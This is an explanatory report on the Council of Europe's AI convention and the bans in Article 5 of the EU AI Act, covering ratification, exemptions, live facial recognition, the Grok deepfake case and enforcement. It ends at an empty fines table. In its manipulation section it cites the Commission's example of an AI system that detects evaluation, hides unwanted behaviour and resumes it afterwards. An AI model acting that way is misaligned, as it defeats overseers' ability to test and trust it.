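# Binding AI rules made by states: the Council of Europe convention and the EU's prohibited practices

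## What are these two laws, and which of their rules bind anyone today?

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence ("the convention") is the first binding international treaty on AI, and it aims to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The AI Act is a European Union law, and its Article 5 lists uses and sales of AI that the Act forbids outright. Both date from 2024. Governments and parliaments made them, whereas many of the other limits on AI now under discussion are proposals from scientists or policies that AI companies adopted. People often call such limits red lines, meaning that nobody may ever cross them, even with safeguards.

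As of early December 2026, all ten prohibitions in Article 5 of the EU AI Act apply across the European Union. The Council of Europe convention doesn't bind anyone yet because too few of its signatories have ratified it.

### The Council of Europe and the European Union

The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 states, based in Strasbourg, that works on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It drafts treaties, and each member state decides whether to join them. The European Union has 27 member states and can pass laws that apply in all of them. Every EU state also belongs to the Council of Europe, whose other 19 members include the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland, Türkiye and Ukraine. The Council of Europe is separate from the similarly named Council of the European Union, an EU body in which ministers from the 27 governments vote on EU laws.

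A committee of the Council of Europe negotiated the convention between June 2022 and March 2024. According to Data Phoenix's *The Council of Europe opened a first-ever international legally binding AI safety*, all 46 member states took part, together with the EU and eleven non-member states, including the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Argentina. Only those who took part may sign the convention now. Other countries, such as India or Brazil, must wait until it is in force and then need an invitation that every existing party agrees to.

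### How a treaty binds and how a regulation binds

A treaty reaches companies and citizens in several steps. A government first signs it, which signals an intention to join. The government later ratifies it, usually after its parliament approves, and so consents to the treaty's obligations and becomes a party. The obligations start only when the treaty enters into force, which normally requires a minimum number of ratifications. Each party must then make its own law and practice match the treaty.

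Article 1(2) of the convention (Council of Europe, 2024) requires each party to "adopt or maintain appropriate legislative, administrative or other measures" and to grade them by how severe and how probable the harm is. It is a framework convention, which means it sets general obligations and leaves each party to choose how to meet them. A company can therefore break only the national laws that a party adopts or maintains to meet those obligations, not the convention itself.

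The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union adopted the AI Act as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 on 13 June 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Because it is an EU regulation, its rules apply directly in all 27 member states without national parliaments having to pass them. Most of its duties fall on providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market or into service, and deployers, who use them. A provider based in California that sells a system in France has to comply.

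Each national government must, however, name a market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems and can order their correction or withdrawal, and must set rules on penalties under the Act. A ban can therefore apply to a company before anyone can punish the company for breaking it, as happened with Article 5.

### Article 5 and the four risk tiers

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, describes the AI Act's four risk categories in its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). The practices prohibited by Article 5 form the highest category. The dates in the table reflect the July 2026 amendments to the Act made by the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

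| Risk tier | What the AI Act does | When the rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Forbids the practice (Article 5) | Eight bans from 2 February 2025, two more from 2 December 2026 |
| High | Allows the system if it meets set requirements | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Transparency | Requires disclosure, for example the marking of AI-generated images | 2 August 2026, with four extra months for the marking of output from generators already on the market |
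| Minimal or none | Adds no requirements specific to the tier | – |

Only the top tier, the prohibited practices, resembles a set of red lines. Software for sorting job applications is in the high-risk tier, so a firm can keep selling it if it meets requirements on matters such as data quality and human oversight. Meeting such requirements does not make a prohibited practice legal, although several of the bans contain conditions and exceptions. The Commission can add or remove high-risk uses by itself, within limits, but changing the list of prohibited practices in Article 5 requires Parliament and the Council to amend the Act.

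The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules and added two prohibitions, but it did not delay the original eight bans. In December 2026, therefore, the seller of the job-application software has another year before the high-risk requirements apply, while anyone engaged in a prohibited practice is already in breach.

### Why the convention is not in force

The Committee of Ministers, the Council of Europe's decision-making body, adopted the convention on 17 May 2024 and opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Under Article 30, five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, must ratify the convention before it can enter into force. It then takes effect on the first day of the month after three more months have passed.

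So far only the European Union has ratified the convention. The European Parliament gave its consent on 11 March 2026, by 455 votes to 101 with 74 abstentions (European Parliament, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, 2026), and the Union ratified on 15 May, during a ministerial session in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). The EU signed the convention in its own right, so its ratification counts toward the five required, but not toward the three that must come from Council of Europe member states, because the EU is not one. Four more ratifications are needed, at least three of them from member states. The fourth could come from any other signatory, such as Canada or Japan.

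EU law prevents France, Germany and Italy from ratifying the convention separately. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) relies on a rule in the EU treaties that only the Union can conclude an international agreement that "may affect common rules or alter their scope". The Commission argued that the convention is an "EU only" agreement because it and the AI Act largely overlap. The governments accepted this in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), of 21 April 2026, which states that "only the Union should become a party to the Convention".

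Once the convention is in force, its parties will meet in a Conference of the Parties to monitor how each of them carries it out. The EU wants 27 votes there, one for each member state. If it cannot get them, under the same decision the Commission should propose that the member states be allowed to join alongside the Union. The parties will settle the voting rules in the twelve months after the convention enters into force, so this fallback cannot help it reach the five ratifications it needs to do so.

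The three ratifications must in practice come from the 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU. Fifteen of them have signed: Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye have not. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, shows no ratification by any of the fifteen, and its column for entry into force is empty. Even if four signatories, three of them from this group, had ratified on 5 December 2026, the convention would not take effect until 1 April 2027.

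The latest change listed on Overheid.nl is dated 29 June 2026, when the database's editors added Albania's signature of two weeks earlier. Since autumn 2025, they have taken between four days and about a month to enter each new signature or ratification, so a very recent ratification could be missing. The convention is unlikely to be in force already without the record showing it, because the fifth ratification would have to date from August 2026 or earlier.

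Some websites wrongly report that the convention entered into force in 2025. An August 2025 update to Werner's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (2024) gives the date as 1 November 2025 and lists the United Kingdom, France and Norway among the states that had ratified it. The United Kingdom and Norway have signed the convention but not ratified it, and France has not signed it in its own name.

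France's position also explains why counts of signatories differ. After Albania signed on 15 June 2026, the Council of Europe (2026) put the total at 21. That figure counts the EU once, alongside the fifteen European states and five others (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay). A Council of Europe leaflet refers to 21 signatories "including all G7 members", but France, Germany and Italy are included only through the EU's signature. Counting the EU as its 27 member states gives a total of 47. Both totals measure political support, since no state has obligations under the convention.

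### When the bans began to apply

The first eight prohibitions of Article 5 have applied since 2 February 2025, so any company that has sold a prohibited system in the EU since then has broken the law. In May 2026, the European Commission reported that the rules for enforcing the bans would apply from 2 August 2026, and that member states were still naming their authorities.

The AI Act's penalty chapter applies from 2 August 2025, according to the amended text of Article 113 reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. The only exception is for fines on providers of general-purpose AI models, the large models that can serve many different purposes. The Act's heaviest penalties are for prohibited practices. Technology's Legal Edge's *Latest wave of obligations under the EU AI Act take effect* (2025) gives the ceiling as 35 million euros or 7 per cent of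 worldwide annual turnover.

The two dates are consistent because the fines and the power to investigate come from different chapters of the Act. Article 99, in the penalty chapter, sets the maximum fines and requires member states to write their own rules on penalties, but it does not empower an authority to open a case. Simmons & Simmons' *Enforcement of the EU AI Act* locates the power to investigate a suspected prohibited system in Article 74, in the chapter on market surveillance. That chapter has no early starting date, so it applies from the Act's general date of 2 August 2026. When the penalty chapter began to apply, lawyers at DLA Piper (2025) wrote that the Act did not clearly give regulators the power to impose the fines unless a state had passed its own enforcement measures.

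A state that legislated early may therefore have been able to act before August 2026. For the Union as a whole, the Commission's date is the better guide, because many states missed the Act's deadline of 2 August 2025 for naming an authority. The Digital Omnibus cites the delay in setting up national authorities as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

National authorities now share enforcement with the AI Office, a part of the Commission. The Digital Omnibus gave the AI Office exclusive supervision of many systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI embedded in the largest online platforms and search engines. The AI Office can investigate, order changes and impose fines up to the same ceilings. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives 2 August 2026 as the start of its enforcement work.

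The two newest bans took effect on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirmed. They cover AI systems that generate intimate images of real people without their consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The first eight bans had applied for eighteen months before the Act's enforcement rules did, but the powers to investigate and fine were already in the law when these two took effect.

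## What does the convention require of states, and what do its exemptions leave out?

Most of the convention's articles require each party to "adopt or maintain" measures that serve a stated aim, such as accountability or privacy. Unlike Article 5 of the AI Act, the convention does not list forbidden practices.

In an explanatory report published alongside the treaty, the drafters describe what they meant by each article (Council of Europe, 2024). According to the report, a government that already has suitable laws can keep them, and it can also rely on guidance and other measures that have no legal force. The drafters wanted states to apply their existing human rights obligations to AI and did not intend to create new human rights. The report is an aid to interpreting the treaty but has no authority to settle its meaning, which is a weakness because several limits on the exemptions appear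 only in the report.

### Principles, remedies and risk management

The convention sets out two general obligations for its parties, followed by seven principles. Article 4 requires parties to take measures to keep AI consistent with human rights law. Article 5 requires them to take measures that seek to prevent the use of AI to undermine democratic institutions, including independent courts. The principles are human dignity and individual autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability, and safe innovation. Some bind parties more strictly than others. A party must adopt or maintain measures "to ensure" accountability, but on safe innovation the treaty only calls on it to let developers test systems under official supervision, "as appropriate".

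The articles on remedies are more concrete. Suppose a benefits office uses an AI system to assess claims and refuses one. Under Article 14, the state must ensure that relevant information about the system and its use is documented and given to authorised bodies and, "where appropriate and applicable", to the claimant. The information must be enough for the claimant to contest the refusal, and the claimant must be able to complain to a competent authority.

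These duties apply only if the AI system has the potential to "significantly affect human rights" and either made the decision or at least "substantially informed" it. According to the explanatory report, each party decides what those phrases mean, consistently with its human rights obligations. The earlier Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gave people a right to have a human review such decisions. The final treaty requires "effective procedural guarantees", and the drafters mention human review only as an example of what those might include.

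Article 16 requires each party to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks of AI systems, and to repeat this work throughout a system's life. The measures must include documentation and, where appropriate, testing before first use. A state can comply by sorting uses into risk categories in its legislation, or by requiring the organisations that run the systems to assess them.

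### Article 16(4) and the missing bans

The convention comes closest to a red line in Article 16(4), which requires every party to consider whether it needs a moratorium, a ban or some other measure for uses of AI that the party itself considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government could decide that social scoring, the rating of people by their behaviour, is incompatible with human rights and then regulate it instead of banning it. Another could find it compatible and do nothing. Neither decision would in itself breach the article.

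The first draft was much stricter. The Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), proposed by the chair of the negotiating committee, would have required states to ban certain practices outright. Public authorities could not have used biometrics, such as face scans, to identify or categorise people or infer their emotions. The draft would also have banned social scoring that decides access to essential services and leads to unjustified treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated part of life.

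By January 2023 the list was gone, and states only had to make it legally possible to impose a ban. The December 2023 draft still required them to "put in place mechanisms" for a moratorium or ban, but this text was in square brackets, which meant that negotiators had not settled it. The Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on artificial intelligence* (2024), dated 15 March, only requires states to "assess the need" for a moratorium or ban.

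The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, whose members come from national parliaments, tried to strengthen the text in 2024. It proposed amendments, including one to allow bans on uses incompatible with human rights, according to the Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*. The Committee of Ministers adopted Article 16(4) almost exactly as it stood in March.

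Article 22 leaves every party free to give wider protection, so any of them may ban whatever practices it chooses, but they could do so without a treaty. Global Partners Digital, a civil society group that observed the negotiations, said in CircleID's *The World's First Treaty on AI* (2024) that EU countries would likely have to ban social scoring because of the AI Act, while other parties might not.

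### Reports, a conference and no court

Within two years of joining, and periodically after that, each party must report to the Conference of the Parties on what it has done about AI in the public and private sectors. The Conference has no fixed timetable. It can make non-binding recommendations on how to interpret or apply the treaty, which the parties should take into account in good faith.

No court enforces the convention. Under Article 29, parties that disagree about its meaning must seek a settlement through negotiation or "any other peaceful means of their choice". The January 2023 draft had mentioned binding arbitration and the International Court of Justice, but only where the states in the dispute agreed to use them. States can still agree to use either under the final text, so the deletion made little legal difference.

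The treaty also does not give individuals an international complaint procedure. The benefits claimant can complain to a national authority. If the state belongs to the Council of Europe, the claimant can also go to the European Court of Human Rights once the national courts have ruled, but that court rules on breaches of the 1950 European Convention on Human Rights, not of the AI convention. Someone in Canada or Japan cannot use the court.

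Most of the pressure to comply therefore has to come from inside each country. Article 26 requires every party to have at least one independent and impartial oversight body with the powers and resources to do its work. An existing data protection or equality authority could take on the role. The explanatory report also allows oversight from within government bodies, provided the overseers keep enough distance from the people they supervise.

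### How the exemptions developed

Article 3 has four exemptions, for private companies, national security, research and national defence. The committee's successive drafts included the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (July 2023) and *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (December 2023). The first three drafts below covered private companies and had no general exemption for national security.

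| Text | Private companies | National security | National defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Covered like public bodies | No exemption, but a ground for restricting some procedural rights | Outside the treaty |
| January 2023 | Covered like public bodies | No exemption; any "legitimate public interest" could justify restricting some rights | Outside the treaty |
| July 2023 | No distinction from public bodies | A ground for limiting the principles where existing law already allowed it | Treated like national security |
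| December 2023 | Three rival options | Four rival options | Proposal to exclude |
| Final text, 2024 | Each party chooses how to address the risks | Parties need not apply the treaty | Outside the treaty |

### The private-sector choice

The convention applies in full to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf, such as a contractor that runs a city's welfare system. For all other private activity, Article 3(1)(b) requires each party to "address risks and impacts" and to declare how it will do so. A party can either apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors or take "other appropriate measures". According to the explanatory report, those measures can be voluntary and need not involve new legislation.

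Global Partners Digital wrote in CircleID that the most contentious subject of the negotiations was whether the convention should cover private entities. Citing leaks and press commentary, it reported that several states, "primarily the United States", did not want the convention to apply to them directly. Civil society observers opposed these states. In a July 2023 joint statement (Digitale Gesellschaft, 2023), a group of organisations asked for a treaty that covered systems from "both public and private entities". The Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) said in its opinion on the draft that it had always wanted the convention to cover private actors.

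The December 2023 options show the range of positions. Option A covered all activities that might interfere with human rights, whoever carried them out. Option B covered public bodies and asked states to take "appropriate steps" on private ones. Option C began like A but let states address private-sector risks "progressively". The final clause is closest to B but adds a public declaration of what each state has chosen. A party can amend its declaration at any time. The drafters expect states that choose other measures to develop their approach over time, but nothing in the treaty prevents a state from scaling back its commitments.

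According to the declarations published by Overheid.nl, the European Union said on ratifying in May 2026 that it would apply Chapters II to VI, which contain the treaty's obligations, to private actors "through the implementation of" the AI Act. In its declaration on signing in May 2025, Ukraine said it would instead take "other appropriate measures", without naming any. Norway also agreed to apply Chapters II to VI to private actors, but did not tie them to a particular law.

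In France, the EU's declaration brings both a private firm's sale of software for ranking job applicants and a retailer's use of it under the convention's obligations. EU law determines what those obligations mean in practice. The AI Act's high-risk requirements will apply to the software from 2 December 2027. If the convention entered into force before then, an applicant rejected by the retailer would have to rely on other EU law until that date. The recitals of the Commission's 2025 proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2025)265* (2025), mention data protection and non-discrimination legislation among the laws that complement the AI Act.

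Once the convention binds Ukraine, its government would have to address the risks of the same software. It could do so through existing labour law or a voluntary code for employers. The convention would not guarantee the applicant the documentation and complaint procedure of Article 14, although Ukraine's other human rights obligations would remain. If a Ukrainian ministry used the software to hire civil servants, the convention's obligations would apply in full, because a ministry is a public authority.

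The main argument for this flexibility is that it attracts members. *The Council of Europe’s draft AI Treaty*, from the Global Governance Institute, observes that fewer states tend to ratify a human rights treaty with rigid provisions, and refers to the need to keep countries such as Canada on board. Stoyanova, a legal scholar, makes the related point in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that the way the treaty covers public and private actors reflects the setting in which states negotiated it.

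The record so far only partly supports this argument. The United States, Canada and Japan signed, and might not have signed a stricter text, but none of them has ratified. Only the EU has ratified, and it accepted the full obligations for private actors. CAIDP reported that the Assembly urged every member state to do the same when it ratifies. Until more states do, the critics are right that a person's protection against a private company's AI depends on which option their government chose.

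### National security

Under Article 3(2), a party does not have to apply the convention to AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", though it may choose to. The exemption comes "with the understanding that" these activities respect international law, including human rights law, and the party's democratic institutions.

In a July 2023 statement, civil society groups opposed "blanket exemptions" for security and defence, according to *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023) by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), an observer in the negotiations. The draft treaty published three days later kept security activities within its scope and allowed states to limit the principles only where their existing law permitted it, but by December the committee was considering full exemptions.

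Small wording changes after December widened the exemption. Three of the four December options covered only "essential" security interests, and they exempted a state's activities "if" it conducted them in line with international law. The negotiators then dropped "essential" and replaced "if" with "with the understanding that". Under the earlier wording, a state that violated human rights would arguably have lost the exemption, but this is less clear under the new wording. CAIDP reported that the Assembly also proposed limiting states' ability to invoke national security, but the March wording survived.

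The drafters reply in the explanatory report that human rights law still applies. They write that any security activity that interferes with human rights must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right and, where the state's treaties require it, be necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. They also kept ordinary policing within the convention, including work on threats to public security, as long as national security interests "are not at stake".

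A police force in a Council of Europe state outside the EU might use face recognition on street cameras to find robbery suspects. The convention applies because this is regular law enforcement. The interior ministry might then relabel the system as a national security tool and use it to identify people at protests. The robbery searches should still fall under the convention, since the exemption covers an activity only "if and insofar" as it relates to national security. But the government can claim the exemption for the protest searches, as the convention does not define national security interests and no international body can overrule the label.

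A protester could still argue before the national courts, and later the European Court of Human Rights, that the surveillance was unlawful, but would first have to find out about it. The drafters explain the convention's documentation duties by noting that people affected by AI may never become aware of it. Even in ordinary policing, a state can withhold some of this information for security reasons. The national security label goes further, because it also removes the convention's duties to assess the system's risks and to place its use under an independent oversight body. National law might still impose these duties.

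The drafters' reply therefore does not answer the criticism of this exemption, because human rights law offers a remedy after the harm, whereas the convention was meant to add protection earlier. The Conference of the Parties is unlikely to provide that protection for EU countries, since the Commission's proposal in EU Monitor would have the Commission "refrain from discussing or taking any position" on national security activities at the Conference. The Commission reasons that national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state.

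### Research before release

Article 3(3) exempts research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company that trains a medical model and tests it on invented patient records would normally fall outside the treaty. If it tested the model in the treatment of real patients, it could lose the exemption. Parties must share information, as appropriate, about risks that researchers discover.

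This exemption is limited because, according to the explanatory report, a system that reaches users must in principle comply with the convention in its design and development too. A developer therefore has reason to keep proper records from the start. It is unclear whether the exemption covers a company that uses a powerful system internally for months before selling it. The treaty does not define "made available for use", and a government could argue that use by staff doesn't count. A party that has chosen "other appropriate measures" for private actors would have wide discretion over such a company in any case.

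### National defence

Article 3(4) reads in full: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." The treaty therefore does not cover an army's target selection software or its AI for logistics. Unlike the exemption for national security, this clause has no human rights condition, though the drafters wrote that international law still covers defence activities.

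The drafters took the wording from the Council of Europe's founding Statute, which places national defence outside the organisation's scope. That is a good answer to the civil society groups on this point. The Council of Europe was a poor forum for a treaty on military AI, and governments that want one would have to negotiate it elsewhere. However, the Statute's clause does not mention national security, so it cannot justify the national security exemption in Article 3(2), which the negotiators chose themselves.

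## What does Article 5 of the EU AI Act forbid, and how firm are the bans?

Under the convention, each party decides whether to ban any use of AI. The EU has already banned ten practices, which are listed in Article 5 of the AI Act. Each ban has several conditions and applies only when a system or its use meets all of them.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) explain how it interprets the original eight bans. The guidelines are not binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means. The Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), added the last two bans in the table.

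| Practice | What triggers the ban | Exceptions and limits |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Harmful manipulation | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques distort behaviour and cause significant harm, or are reasonably likely to | No listed exception; lawful persuasion and lesser harm fall outside |
| (b) Exploiting vulnerabilities | The system exploits age, disability or a social or economic situation, with the same effect on behaviour and the same harm threshold | As for manipulation |
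| (c) Social scoring | A score based on behaviour or personal traits leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context, or to unjustified or disproportionate treatment | No listed exception; credit scoring that avoids these effects is high-risk instead |
| (d) Predicting crimes by individuals | The prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits | Support for a human assessment based on verifiable facts about a crime; predictions about places |
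| (e) Scraping faces | An AI tool gathers facial images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras for a recognition database | No listed exception; collection aimed at specific people falls outside |
| (f) Emotion recognition | The system infers emotions from biometric data at work or in education | Medical or safety reasons |
| (g) Biometric categorisation | The system uses a person's biometric data to infer race, political opinions, union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation | Labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric data |
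| (h) Live biometric identification | Use in real time, in publicly accessible spaces, for law enforcement | Three purposes, each subject to national law and prior authorisation |
| (ba) Intimate images without consent | The system makes realistic intimate material of an identifiable person and meets the test in Article 5(1a) | Explicit consent; edits that do not increase exposure |
| (bb) Child sexual abuse material | The system makes such material and meets the test in Article 5(1a) | Defences in national law, for example for criminal investigations |

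A small change in use can decide whether a ban applies. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of a call centre that uses webcams and voice recognition to track its employees' anger, which is prohibited. If the call centre tracked only its customers' anger, the system would be high-risk rather than prohibited, because the ban covers only workplaces and education.

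### Harmful manipulation

The ban on manipulation applies only if an AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These must seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, or be intended to, and lead them to a choice they would not otherwise have made. That choice must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

The ban on manipulation can apply even if nobody intended to manipulate. The European Commission notes that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data. One of its examples of deception is a system that detects when it is being evaluated, stops its unwanted behaviour and resumes it afterwards. The ban may cover such a system if significant harm is reasonably likely. It would not normally cover a chatbot that makes factual errors if the company has warned users and built in safeguards.

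The Act does not define significant harm. Under the guidelines, it can be physical, psychological or financial, and authorities should consider its severity, scale and duration, whether it is reversible, and how vulnerable the people affected are. A well-being chatbot that urges users to exercise hard without rest or water is illegal if some users are likely to follow the advice and could have a heart attack, and the provider has taken no suitable precautions. This applies even if the provider wanted to improve people's health. Advice that led only to bruises would usually fall below the threshold, though an authority might judge it differently if the users were children.

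An authority can act before a user is seriously harmed, but it must establish a plausible link between the technique, the user's decision and the harm. That could be difficult with an AI companion app that makes people emotionally dependent over many months. The provider can argue that a user's distress came from events in their private life that it could not have foreseen, and the guidelines exclude such harm.

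### Live facial recognition by police

Article 5(1)(h) applies to real-time remote biometric identification. This usually means comparing faces in a camera feed with a database as people walk past, but it also includes recognition by voice or gait. Unlike the other nine bans, this one forbids only the use of a system, so companies can still sell the technology in the EU.

The ban covers use for law enforcement in places open to the public, such as streets, shops and stadiums. It does not cover prisons, border checkpoints or online spaces. A bank that looks for fraudsters on its own behalf also falls outside the ban, although data protection law still applies. If the police instruct the bank to do it for them, the ban applies.

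The police may use live recognition for only three purposes:

- to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- to prevent an imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- to find suspects of serious crimes that the Act lists and that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

The police can use these exceptions only if their member state has passed a law permitting live recognition for one or more of the three purposes. They must also assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system in a non-public part of an EU database, and obtain authorisation for each use from a court or an independent authority.

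For example, if the police think someone who has abducted a child is driving to another town, they can ask a judge to authorise live recognition in a defined area for a limited time. In an emergency they can start immediately but must request authorisation within 24 hours. If the judge refuses, they must stop and delete the data and results. They could not use live recognition to look for a shoplifter, because no exception covers shoplifting.

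Hungary tested the limits of this ban soon after it began to apply. In March 2025 its parliament outlawed events such as Budapest Pride and allowed the police to use facial recognition to identify people who attended. Attending an outlawed march is a minor offence, so identifying marchers does not fit any of the three purposes. But the ban covers only identification in real time, which means without a significant delay. The European Commission considers a delay significant at least once the person is likely to have left the place. Police would therefore break the ban if they identified marchers on the spot. Searching the recordings the next day would instead count as using a high-risk system, though it could lead to the same fine for the marcher.

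### Military use, national security and other exclusions

The Act does not apply to AI systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Article 5 therefore does not cover an army's targeting software, or an intelligence agency's live facial recognition, even if a private contractor operates the facial recognition system.

The word "exclusively" makes this exclusion narrower than the convention's exemption for national security. The Act applies if a police force borrows the intelligence agency's system to look for robbery suspects. It also applies to a company that sells one system for both policing and national security. No court has the role of defining national security under the convention, but the EU's Court of Justice has defined it and ruled that invoking it does not release a state from EU law. Governments therefore cannot escape the Act simply by relabelling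 police work as national security.

The Act also excludes research and testing before a system reaches the market, unless the tests take place in real-world conditions. A developer may therefore study manipulative techniques in a laboratory. Foreign authorities that cooperate with European police are exempt if the agreement adequately protects fundamental rights. Private individuals have no duties as deployers when they use AI for purely personal purposes. Open-source systems are exempt from many of the Act's rules, but the bans still apply to them.

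Ireland and Denmark have special positions under the EU treaties. Ireland may choose not to apply the rules on live recognition by police. Denmark may choose not to fully apply those rules, or the parts of the bans on crime prediction and biometric categorisation that also rest on the EU's data protection powers.

### The Grok scandal and the two new bans

In late December 2025 and January 2026, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, xAI's Grok, to undress people in photographs. Grok produced sexualised images of many women and some children. The Commission opened an investigation in January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

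None of the eight bans in the AI Act clearly applied to AI systems that generate sexual deepfakes. The European Commission concluded in its May 2026 report that the bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerabilities did not cover them. Those bans apply when an AI system distorts a person's own behaviour, and a sexual deepfake does not manipulate its victim into doing anything.

The Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, before the scandal, to simplify the AI Act. Parliament and the Council added the two bans during their negotiations and adopted the regulation on 8 July 2026.

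The ban on intimate images covers only realistic depictions of exposed intimate parts or sexually explicit activity. It does not cover partly nude images in which the intimate parts stay hidden. An edit that puts a clothed woman in a bikini would therefore usually fall outside Article 5, although many of the requests to Grok were for such edits. Other laws, such as those on privacy and image rights, may still protect her.

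### How the test in Article 5(1a) works

Without safeguards, many image generators could produce a nude picture of a real person. To avoid banning all of them, Article 5(1a) sets separate conditions for providers and deployers.

A provider breaks the law if the intended purpose of its system is to make the forbidden material. A provider also breaks the law if its system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can obtain without significant technical modification. A deployer breaks the law only if it uses a system for the purpose of making the material.

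A "nudifier" app turns a photograph of a clothed person into a nude image, and that intended purpose is enough to make it illegal. Its provider could keep it on the market only with a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the explicit consent of the person shown. Consent makes no difference if that person is a child.

Suppose a general image model has weak safeguards, and a simple request for a nude picture of a named actor works every time. The outcome is foreseeable and reproducible, so the provider's defence depends on its safeguards. The recitals of the Digital Omnibus mention safeguards such as refusal training, content filters and abuse detection. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the outcome or make it sufficiently unlikely. A filter that blocked only a few words would probably fail this test, which would make selling the model illegal.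 An advertising agency that used the same model to draw landscapes would not be in breach.

If a user finds wording that defeats a state-of-the-art filter, the provider is not automatically at fault, but it must take reasonable steps to correct misuse that it observes or that others report. The user's conduct falls within the ban because the recitals expressly cover deployers who circumvent safeguards. A private individual might try to rely on the exclusion for personal activity. Under the Commission's guidelines, which predate the new bans, criminal activity is never purely personal, so whether the exclusion applies may depend on whether making the image is a crime under national law.

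### The Commission's first annual review

The Commission must assess every year whether the list of bans needs to change. In its first review, it looked for practices that undermine EU values or fundamental rights, are not on the current list, and are not fully covered by other EU laws.

The evidence came from member states, a public consultation and a database of AI incidents. The consultation, held in June and July 2025, drew 547 responses, and just over 10 per cent of respondents proposed new bans. The Commission counted people who skipped the question as satisfied with the list, so the level of satisfaction is uncertain.

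The Commission also screened 3,791 incidents from a database run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. Almost half fell outside the AI Act or under other EU laws. The Commission selected about 30 per cent for closer study. Around two thirds of these (roughly 750) concerned practices that were already banned or might deserve a ban. The database relies mostly on media reports from around the world, so these figures do not measure how common each harm is in Europe.

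| Practice | The Commission's conclusion |
|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material | Potential gap in Article 5 |
| AI that develops or distributes malware | Existing law seems sufficient; monitor |
| Emotion recognition in migration | No immediate need for a ban; monitor |
| Manipulative interfaces and addictive design | Existing bans cover the worst cases; monitor |
| AI for scams and financial fraud | Existing bans may apply if the financial harm is significant; monitor |
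| Voice clones in consumer apps, AI personas for political messaging | Does not appear to meet the threshold for a ban |

The Commission found the gap on sexual deepfakes in data on incidents from January 2024 to May 2025, before the Grok scandal. Respondents to the consultation had also raised the gap.

One member state proposed a ban on AI that makes malware. The Commission replied that EU cybersecurity legislation and the directive on attacks against information systems seemed to cover the risk. This argument is not decisive, because Parliament and the Council banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material even though EU criminal law already covered such material, including synthetic images. A ban under the AI Act can stop a provider from selling a system before anyone commits a crime with it, and the same reasoning could apply to malware.

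The Commission's reason for declining to ban emotion recognition in migration is weaker still. It had no evidence that the high-risk rules were insufficient, but those rules had not begun to apply, so no such evidence could exist. The Commission acknowledged that it had little practical experience to draw on, and most of the member states it consulted thought it was too early to change the list.

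### Enforcement, fines and cases

National market surveillance authorities enforce most of the bans, and anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to them. The European Data Protection Supervisor supervises the EU's own institutions. Grok would come under the AI Office, because xAI built it on its own model and X is one of the largest online platforms. A national authority would still supervise a separate company that used Grok to make illegal images.

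The AI Office can inspect a company's premises, demand access to its AI systems and accept binding commitments instead of ruling that the company broke the law. If a national authority asks the Office to act, the Office must say within four months whether it will. It must publish its decisions, including the names of the companies and any penalties.

The maximum fine is normally 35 million euros or 7 per cent of turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower.

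| Company | 7 per cent of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
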